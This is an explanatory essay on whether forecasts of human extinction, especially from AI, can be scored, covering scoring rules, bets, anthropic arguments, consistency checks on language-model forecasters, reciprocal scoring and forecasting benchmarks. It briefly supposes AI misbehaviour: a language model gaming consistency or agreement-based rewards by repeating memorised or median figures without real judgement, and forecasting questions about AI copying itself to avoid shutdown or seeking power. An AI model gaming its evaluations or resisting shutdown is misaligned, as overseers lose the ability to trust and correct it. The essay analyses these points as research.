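One forecaster's probabilities for rare events can be tested against a long list of independent rare events with clear answers. The list should contain roughly three divided by the forecast probability. If the forecasts were right, the chance that none of the events happened would be about 5%, which is low enough to make the forecasts suspect if none did. If the true chances were one in a million, no events would be the expected result.

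| Probability given to each event | Independent events, none happening, that would make the forecasts suspect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Scoring many forecasts together tells us much less if the events are not independent. Three hundred questions about whether particular banks will fail this year are closer to one question about a financial crisis than to 300 separate ones. Suppose the forecast for each bank is 1%. In the extreme case, where all 300 banks fail together or not at all, there is a 99% chance of seeing no failures even if the forecasts are right.

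It would be easier to test language models this way than people, because a model can answer thousands of questions about rare accidents, illnesses or equipment failures in an afternoon. If a model gave a 1% probability to events that happen once in 100,000 cases, its developers would soon discover the error. There is no similar set of cases for human extinction, because there is only one human species and it can go extinct only once.

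Disasters short of extinction are more common and leave survivors who can score the forecasts, but a good record on them may not carry over to the most extreme events. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Probability Conflation* that skill at predicting whether losses will exceed a threshold does not imply skill at predicting how far they will exceed it. In wars and pandemics, the largest events can be many times worse than the typical ones, so a small error in a probability can correspond to a very large error in the number of deaths. Suppose the chance of a death toll above K is inversely proportional to the square root of K. If a forecaster gives twice the true probability of exceeding a certain toll, the toll that actually has that probability of being exceeded is only a quarter as large.

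Taleb and colleagues' objection applies most directly to questions about catastrophe. In their formulas, expected losses can be infinite, but expected deaths can't be, because no disaster can kill more people than exist. Extinction is that upper limit, so a question about it doesn't leave the severity open. But a forecaster's success with events that kill a thousand people isn't enough to infer the answer.

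### Which mistakes cost more

The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of small risks more than overestimates. If the true chance of an event is 1% and a forecaster says one in a million, the average penalty is 0.082 points more than for the right answer. If the two numbers are swapped, it is 0.010 points more. Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of 10,000, but the extra penalty for the underestimate is eight times as large. A forecaster who says zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Under the Brier score, the extra penalty is about 0.0001 points for either mistake, which is so small that it hardly discourages them.

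Narayanan and Kapoor see this asymmetry as one reason estimates of extinction risk may be too high. They argue that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind would rationally report something near the top of it. They specify in a footnote that the best report is the mean of the range. For example, someone who considers 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million equally plausible should report the average, about 1 in 300, even though the middle value is 1 in 10,000.

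If the three values deserve equal weight, 0.34% is the forecaster's probability and not an exaggeration, and in a large collection of such cases about 0.34% of the events would happen. But the mean is very sensitive to the highest value. If the forecaster dropped 1 in 100 as implausible, the mean of the other two would be about 0.005%, or 67 times lower.

The infinite penalty for wrongly forecasting zero cannot be applied to extinction, because nobody would survive to impose it. The seven XPT participants who gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero could therefore never be penalized for it. People who have learned from ordinary questions to avoid zero may still do so here out of habit. That habit would raise estimates, while being scored only if humanity survives would lower them. The two effects might partly cancel, but nobody can measure either against the true risk.

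A scoring rule can also let its users choose whether to penalize underestimates or overestimates more heavily. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed one for estimates of how often a small language model produces a particular word, with true frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Users control the balance of penalties with a single setting, and the score stays finite even when the estimate is zero. An estimation method that tended to overestimate scored better when underestimates were penalized heavily, while a less biased method often scored better when the penalties were balanced.

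The rule compares each estimate with the true frequency, which Parulekar and Liu need for their test cases. Nobody knows that frequency for extinction, so the rule can't score these forecasts. It otherwise seems well suited to extinction, where many people would rather overestimate the danger than miss it.

### Betting on the end of the world

Bets are another way to penalize bad forecasts financially. An ordinary bet on extinction is pointless for the pessimist, who would be dead if they won. Instead, the optimist can pay first, and the pessimist can repay a larger sum later if humanity has survived.

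In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Caplan wins as long as biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if people had survived but permanently lost control to AI.

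Without interest, someone who takes $100 now and owes $200 later comes out ahead on average only if the chance of doom is above 50%. But interest matters over 13 years, because money earning 5.5% a year above inflation doubles in that time. Caplan describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. For Yudkowsky, it amounts to a loan at that rate. A bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so even a convinced pessimist should prefer the bank if it charges less.

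Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a second wager on the same deadline, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. With less than four years left, Colbourn was in effect borrowing at 19% a year or more, which few people would do unless they thought the danger was both high and close. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, another opponent reports a much larger bet, paying Colbourn €10,000 on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn expected artificial general intelligence within five years and put the chance of doom, once it arrives, at about 90%. This opponent guessed that the yearly risk of extinction was one in ten million.

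These bets show that some people will stake money on their beliefs, but they are poor measures of probability. A bet shows only whether a person's probability is above or below the threshold set by the odds, and people may have other reasons to take part. Colbourn's opponent wanted to win money for animal welfare charities. In the terms of the 2017 bet, Yudkowsky explained that he was trying to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world. The result will also be weak evidence. If a pessimist gave extinction a 50% chance and an optimist gave it almost none, survival would favour the optimist by only about 2 to 1.

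Caplan adds that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks a sincere one would. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who expects the end within a few years, though the enjoyment might be brief, and the borrower will be in trouble if the world survives. It doesn't work against moderate estimates. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.14% a year. The interest rate on even a cheap loan is far higher, so a person who sincerely believes the 10% estimate has almost no extra reason to borrow.

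Larger markets would have the same trouble. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a forum post, points out that traders who overestimate the risk of a great disaster gradually lose money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes, so prices would tend to be too low. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges, whose value would rise with the danger, but their owners would profit only if the disaster happened and the refuges honoured the tickets. The post recommends markets in near misses instead, such as asteroids passing between the Earth and the Moon or conventional wars involving nuclear powers, because these happen repeatedly and traders survive to settle their bets.

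Extinction risk could even distort market prices on other questions. *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives a toy example of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. The buyer has a 50% chance of winning the $1, a 33% chance of losing the stake and a 17% chance of breaking even. Extinction fits the break-even case, because a trader who doesn't survive has no use for money either way. The buyer should be willing to pay up to 60 cents, since the event happens in 60% of the cases where the buyer doesn't break even. Anyone who read that price as a probability would overestimate the event's chance by ten percentage points.

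### What survival so far can show

Humanity's long survival seems to be evidence that extinction is unlikely. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to calculate a limit on the natural risk. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million, so the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000.

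The objection to treating humanity's survival so far as evidence of low risk is that nobody could have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that even if cosmic disasters typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had been lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of disasters that would leave no observers. In a familiar comparison, someone who catches only long fish in a net with six-inch holes has learned little about how many small ones live in the pond.

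Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would avoid the problem. If sterilising disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this that such disasters happen to a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no such detour is necessary, because rational belief depends on the evidence people have, even if they could not have had different evidence. Thomas imagines that a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and that each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. If the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2, survivors will typically look back on eruptions in only 1 generation out of 11, because histories with more eruptions rarely leave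 survivors. This seems to justify multiplying the observed rate by 5.5 to estimate the true one.

Thomas replies that the correction forgets how unlikely such a long survival would be if eruptions really were that common. The effects cancel. Suppose the survivors find one eruption in 11 generations. The chance of one particular history of this kind, with eruption probability P, is:

P × (1 − P)¹⁰ × 0.1

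The final 0.1 is the chance of surviving the eruption. It is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect how the values compare. The rest of the formula is about 72 times larger for P = 1/11 than for P = 1/2. The survivors should therefore use the observed rate as their rough estimate of P, as they would estimate a coin's bias from a series of tosses.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would exist whatever happened here. The Martian can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. The survivors on Earth know the same facts, so they should draw the same conclusion. This argument assumes that learning whether one is the human or the Martian provides no evidence about volcanoes. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about the underlying principles.

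Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the objection seriously, and it hardly changed their result. In their simplest model, the upper limit on the yearly risk rises only from 6.9 to 8.3 in 100,000, even if intelligent observers normally take an extremely long time to appear. In a dangerous world, the few species that became observers would have done so quickly, so they would have a short history, unlike humans. The limit fails only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

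If Thomas is right, future survival also counts at face value, as evidence of 1.11 to 1 in the earlier example. Survival can be evidence about a forecast that someone has already made honestly, but a rule that scores forecasts only if humanity survives still rewards the forecaster for giving a probability of zero.

Whichever side is right, the record is far shorter for nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now, so our survival is only 2.3 times as likely with no risk as with a 1% yearly risk. Yet a 1% yearly risk would mean a 52% chance of extinction by 2100, about 700 times the XPT superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons. The record is shorter still for recent AI. Even with a 10% risk of extinction every year since the release of ChatGPT, humanity would have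 had a 66% chance of surviving the four years to date.

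## Can such forecasts be checked without waiting for the outcome?

Human survival to 2100 would be weak evidence about most extinction forecasts, and it would come too late to inform decisions today. Researchers have therefore looked for checks they can make now or within a few years. They compare a forecaster's answers with each other, with those of other good forecasters, or with nearer events that ought to happen first if the forecaster is right.

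### Answers that cannot all be right

Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning has made a mistake, and nobody needs to wait for the vote to see it. A test of this kind is a consistency check. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried ten of them on language models. Three of the rules they tested cover many questions about extinction:

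- Complements: the probabilities that an event happens and that it doesn't happen add up to 100%.
- Conjunctions: two events together are never likelier than either one alone.
- Conditional probability: the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both.

Suppose a model answers these questions in three separate conversations (the figures are invented):

- Will AI that outperforms people at nearly all work exist before 2100? 80%
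- If it does, will it cause human extinction before 2100? 15%
- Will such AI exist and cause human extinction before 2100? 5%

The 80% and the 15% imply 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% for the last question, so at least one of the three answers is wrong, though we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

A bettor who trades at the model's own odds can profit from the contradiction. The bettor buys a ticket for $5 that pays $100 if the AI exists and causes extinction, and sells two others. One sells for $15 and pays $100 if the AI causes extinction, with a full refund if the AI never exists. The other pays $15 if the AI exists and sells for $12, the fair price given an 80% chance that it will exist.

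| What happens | $5 ticket bought | $15 ticket sold | $12 ticket sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never exists | −$5 | $0 | +$12 | +$7 |
| It exists and humanity survives | −$5 | +$15 | −$3 | +$7 |
| It exists and causes extinction | +$95 | −$85 | −$3 | +$7 |

The guaranteed $7 is the gap between 12% and 5%. Nobody would collect it after an extinction, but the check still works because the profit only measures the contradiction. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives this exposure to a sure loss as the classical reason why forecasts should obey the rules of probability.

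Paleka and colleagues score inconsistency in the same spirit. They treat a model's answers as prices in a market and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee, a practice known as arbitrage. If a model gives an event the probability a and its opposite the probability b, the score is:

−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Consistent answers score zero. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing. They allow some tolerance because a model's answers vary a little between runs.

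That threshold is far too lenient for extinction. A model that gives extinction a 1% chance and survival a 99.99% chance scores about 0.008 and passes, although its second answer implies an extinction risk of 0.01%, a hundredth of its first. Checks on very small probabilities would need a stricter limit or one that compares ratios.

### Do consistent models forecast better?

Consistency would be a useful substitute for accuracy if the two were correlated. Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 242 questions from prediction sites and 1,000 questions based on news articles. All the questions had known answers, so they could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that the most inconsistent forecasters are also the least accurate.

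| Check | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| At least one event happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Perhaps the conditional check works best because it requires some understanding of how two events are related, whereas a model can make two opposite answers add up to 100% without knowing anything about the event.

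Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Errors on a general knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not much below the ten checks combined. The forecasting questions also resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 further checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will allow a longer test, though still a short one compared with forecasts for 2100.

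Studies disagree on how common inconsistency still is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models were reliable when one outcome excluded or included another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found many inconsistencies when GPT-5.1 answered related questions one at a time, even with web search.

The newest models also differ a lot from each other. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability, under which a probability must equal the weighted average of its values in each possible case. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a newspaper among them may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall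 chance must be:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the average implied by its other answers. The average gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For a direct answer of 10%, a gap of 0.08 could mean that the other answers imply 10.7%, and a gap of 0.37 that they imply 13.9%.

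Some of this inconsistency was random. Potash repeated a subset of the questions in three wordings and found that GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but more of it persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning didn't help, and the two most consistent models wrote the least reasoning.

In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was below 0.1. This is partly unavoidable, because two very different estimates of the same quantity can't both be close to the truth. But the size of the gap doesn't show which estimate is worse. When the gap was large, the average implied by the model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28%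 of the time for Claude Haiku.

None of this covers probabilities as small as most extinction forecasts. Potash chose questions whose correct answers lay between 10% and 90%, and counted any answer below 1% as 1%, so 0.9% and 0.0001% would have counted as the same answer.

### Consistent and badly wrong

The model in the earlier example could fix its contradiction by raising its last answer from 5% to 12%. It would then pass, but so would a model with a completely different view of the danger:

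| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| It causes extinction, if it exists | 15% | 0.01% |
| It exists and causes extinction | 12% | 0.008% |

Model A and Model B both have perfect consistency scores, but if Model B is right, Model A overstates the risk by a factor of 1,500. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) illustrates this with a fair coin. Someone who gives heads 60% and tails 40% is consistent but wrong, and a few hundred tosses would reveal the error.

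Removing contradictions does not reliably improve a forecast. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of correcting GPT-5.1's answers to groups of related questions. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set removed every violation they measured and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A language model with no special training for the task also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4% worse. The most accurate method used a second model trained to read the reasoning behind each answer before revising it. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, although it left between 10% and 18% of the inconsistency. Without the written reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%.

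Paleka and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o mini. When they forced its answers to obey one consistency rule, it didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several checks. Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of real forecasting questions and found that it contradicted itself less, although they had not trained it for consistency.

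A language model could also pass a consistency check by repeating a set of published estimates it has memorised, such as Ord's list of risks by cause, without judging any of the risks. If developers train models on these checks, passing them will be even weaker evidence that a model can judge the risks.

A failed check is much more informative than a passed one. Researchers could easily ask each of Kauk's models for the probability of extinction by 2050 and by 2100, from AI and from any cause, and for the matching probabilities of survival. If a model gave AI alone a higher probability than all causes together, neither number would be reliable.

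### Predicting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasters with each other. An organiser divides people with strong forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate, then asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes. If prizes depended on whether extinction occurred, forecasters would have an incentive to report a probability of zero, since only survivors could collect. Reciprocal scoring removes that incentive because it pays within days instead of decades.

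*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that this can also bring out honest forecasts. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully can best predict that team's answer by estimating the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a natural meeting point for people who cannot otherwise coordinate.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, find 100 million in a quick web search, or arrive at 500 million through serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three write 0, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, and the same is true if they all write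 100 million.

Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. The only stable outcome is then 500 million. So the method works only if hard work brings people closer to the truth and there is no easier way to predict what the others will write.

The mathematical model assumes that research gives each forecaster an estimate scattered around the true value, and that more effort reduces the scatter. If the estimates are instead scattered around the truth plus an error that everyone shares, the best prediction of the other team's answer contains the same error, and both teams win prizes for agreeing on a wrong answer.

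### What the experiments tested

Karger and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,284 people forecast ten subjects, such as oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases, about three and a half weeks ahead. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and told a third group that nobody would score their answers. On the main measure, the two prize groups did equally well, and both beat the unscored group. On a second measure, which also covered how uncertain people said they were, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding matching.

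These participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of better forecasters, not those of a team of people like themselves. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that this differs from the method's central idea. The participants may have seen the superforecasters as a close substitute for the truth, which would give them a good reason to be accurate. Two equally uncertain teams have less reason to see each other as a substitute for the truth.

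The second study was closer to the problem of extinction because most of its forecasts were about policies that the government never adopted, so nobody could check them. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies, including a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order. The two teams' estimates of lives saved put the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

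Later research partly supported the teams' ranking. Like the teams, later researchers concluded that banning large gatherings did relatively little. The teams considered a stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, but several later studies, which defined such orders less strictly, found only weak evidence for that.

The forecasters also predicted total deaths without a new policy, which Karger and colleagues could compare with the actual figures. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020, and the reported number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the toll had almost reached 317,000 by the end of September. The forecasters agreed closely on the policies but still made a large error about the pandemic itself. After the tournament, 7 of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

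The XPT used the same idea for its long-range questions, and people who predicted others' answers well gave lower probabilities of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand those opponents' arguments better, which would favour the lower numbers.

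That is possible, but people also tend to assume that others share their opinions. Anyone with an unusually high forecast would then misjudge the group, whether or not the forecast was right. If the true risk were 20%, a forecaster who knew it could have won the prize only by correctly predicting everyone else's mistaken forecasts.

### The easy answer for a language model

The answers of Kauk's models cluster around 10%, so language models can easily predict each other's answers. If a developer rewarded a model for matching the median of those answers, it could write 10% every time and receive the full reward without considering any arguments about AI.

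For a language model, the equivalent of the quick web search in Karger and colleagues' example is the set of published medians, which it doesn't even need to search for. The XPT results, the surveys of AI researchers and Ord's estimates may all be in its training text. Li and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model to ignore these figures probably won't work. An organiser could choose a risk that nobody has polled people about, but mostly the same articles and arguments would still shape the models' answers.

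Separating the models into teams would do little to fix this. Two copies of one model can predict each other without communicating, and models from different developers may share errors from the same sources.

Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to leave out unusual knowledge. In Lehmann's example, two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx" if the other player is unlikely to know the species. To address this, Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty models trained on much the same text don't have independent chances, so they could easily all miss it.

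Rewarding agreement could work even less well when it is repeated. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people played many rounds of a simple game that rewarded them for matching each other's reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while people who received a fixed payment were more honest. Training a language model involves far more rounds than any human experiment, so rewarding agreement would probably produce agreement whether or not the model's estimates were accurate.

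Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and considers the evidence too weak yet to recommend any of them for practical use. Even the inventors of reciprocal scoring, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, advise in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that people trust such measures only where they demonstrably reduce errors or predict real outcomes.

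### Events that should come first

Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction by 2100 probably expects other events to happen earlier. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find the most informative of these events. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. A conditional tree shows these events as branches, with a new probability of extinction at the end of each.

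The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives in some country. Any of several events would count, such as asset freezes that affect at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or restrictions that prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

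Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it happened or didn't. From this the researchers calculated the value of information, which measures how much someone expects their forecast to change after learning whether the event happened. This value is low if the event almost certainly won't happen or if it wouldn't change anyone's forecast. The scores below are percentages of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether AI will cause extinction.

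| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems seriously restrict people's lives in some country by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technology behind current AI | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites | 0.28% |

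Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites. For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant. These ratios are rough because they come from only eight people making quick judgements about tiny probabilities. Even the best question would provide only about 6% of the information that the outcome itself would, and the answer may not come until 2050.

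In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, answering even one of the best near-term questions, about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would close only about 5% of the gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain part of the difficulty in the project's full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*: the two groups would mostly change their minds for different reasons. The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about AI safety research, while those for the sceptics were more often about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic growth and progress in many AI abilities, though often discussed, were weak indicators for both groups.

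Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the question was informative mainly because a change of mind among trusted people would signal surprising new evidence. It would be a poor indicator for language models, since a model trained on those people's writing might simply copy their new opinion.

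Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, reports that experts and superforecasters often gave similar answers to the XPT's short-range questions while disagreeing strongly about extinction. If both groups give an event a 20% chance and it happens, that provides no evidence about which group is right.

### From an early sign to a new forecast

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how an early sign should change a forecast. A sceptic puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 1%, well above the median for the project's sceptics, and gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. The sceptic's forecast will rise to 3.37% if the sign appears and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent because their weighted average, 0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41%, is about 1%, the original forecast.

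Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the sceptic must believe about the sign:

- Chance of the sign if catastrophe is coming: 0.20 × 0.0337 / 0.01 ≈ 67%
- Chance of the sign if it isn't: 0.20 × 0.9663 / 0.99 ≈ 19.5%
- Strength of the evidence: 67 / 19.5 ≈ 3.45
- Odds before the sign: 1 to 99
- Odds after the sign: 3.45 to 99, or about 3.37%

In 2030 everyone will know whether the sign has appeared, so the 20% forecast will get a score. The 3.37% will not. Compare the sceptic with a second, invented forecaster who thinks the sign has nothing to do with catastrophe:

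| | Sceptic | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign by 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it appears | 3.37% | 0.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.41% | 0.1% |
| Brier score if the sign appears | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The two forecasters get the same score whatever happens, even though their forecasts of catastrophe after the sign differ by a factor of 34. To find out who was right about how the sign relates to catastrophe, someone would have to observe many worlds in which the sign appeared and count the catastrophes. A good record on early signs would show that a forecaster understands the near future of AI, but it would still be just as hard to test whether and how that future leads to extinction.

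McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking people again from 2030 to see whether they change their forecasts as they said they would. A sceptic who said a particular sign would raise their forecast, but who stays at 1% after it appears, would need to explain why, although other news may have pushed the forecast down in the meantime. This would be another consistency check, between answers given years apart.

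This test would be harder to run with language models, because the models of 2026 will be long out of date by 2030. A newer model isn't the same forecaster, and its training data will include both reports that the sign appeared and thousands of people's opinions about what it meant. If its estimate is higher, that may be because of the evidence or because the model is repeating the commentary. It would be fairer to keep an old model available, give it a plain description of the event, and compare its new estimate with its earlier one.

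## Does skill on ordinary forecasting questions carry over to extinction?

Nobody can score an extinction forecast, so people who trust one often point to the forecaster's record on other questions. Superforecasters have predicted elections, wars and prices more accurately than most people, so their way of weighing evidence probably works on other subjects too. On this argument, their 0.38% estimate of the probability of extinction by AI deserves more weight than a stranger's guess. If AI systems now forecast as well as superforecasters, the systems' estimates would deserve similar weight.

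There is some evidence that forecasts can be reliable across many subjects. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million prediction-market contracts with known outcomes, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Events happened about as often as their prices implied. But different people trade in different markets, so this doesn't show that a forecaster's skill in one subject carries over to another.

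For the argument to support the language models' 10% estimate, the good forecasting record must also belong to the models that gave that estimate, and extinction must be similar enough to the questions in the record.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores people's and AI systems' forecasts of future events as the outcomes become known. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket and concern one-off events more often than the dataset questions do.

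In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so superforecasters could still have a modest lead over those systems that the data don't clearly show. The institute also notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

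The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered different questions since. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams. It adds that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little more than a sports database. The company's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, points out that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons. These criticisms are fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest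 in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots the same new questions. The score for a yes-or-no question is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' average score was −20, which on a yes-or-no question means they gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 their average was −0.26, or about 0.3% less (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a difference far too small to rule out chance. The professionals also have some of the advantages of a team, since Metaculus let them see and discuss each other's forecasts in the spring round, which they won by a statistically insignificant 1.25 points.

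The best AI systems are therefore close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. A typical question in the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

### Starting from the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, many systems are given a good answer in their prompt: the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. The superforecasters also had such a price. Good Judgment cites the benchmark's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

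Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged (*The Copier Line*). The scores below use ForecastBench's scale, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
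| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

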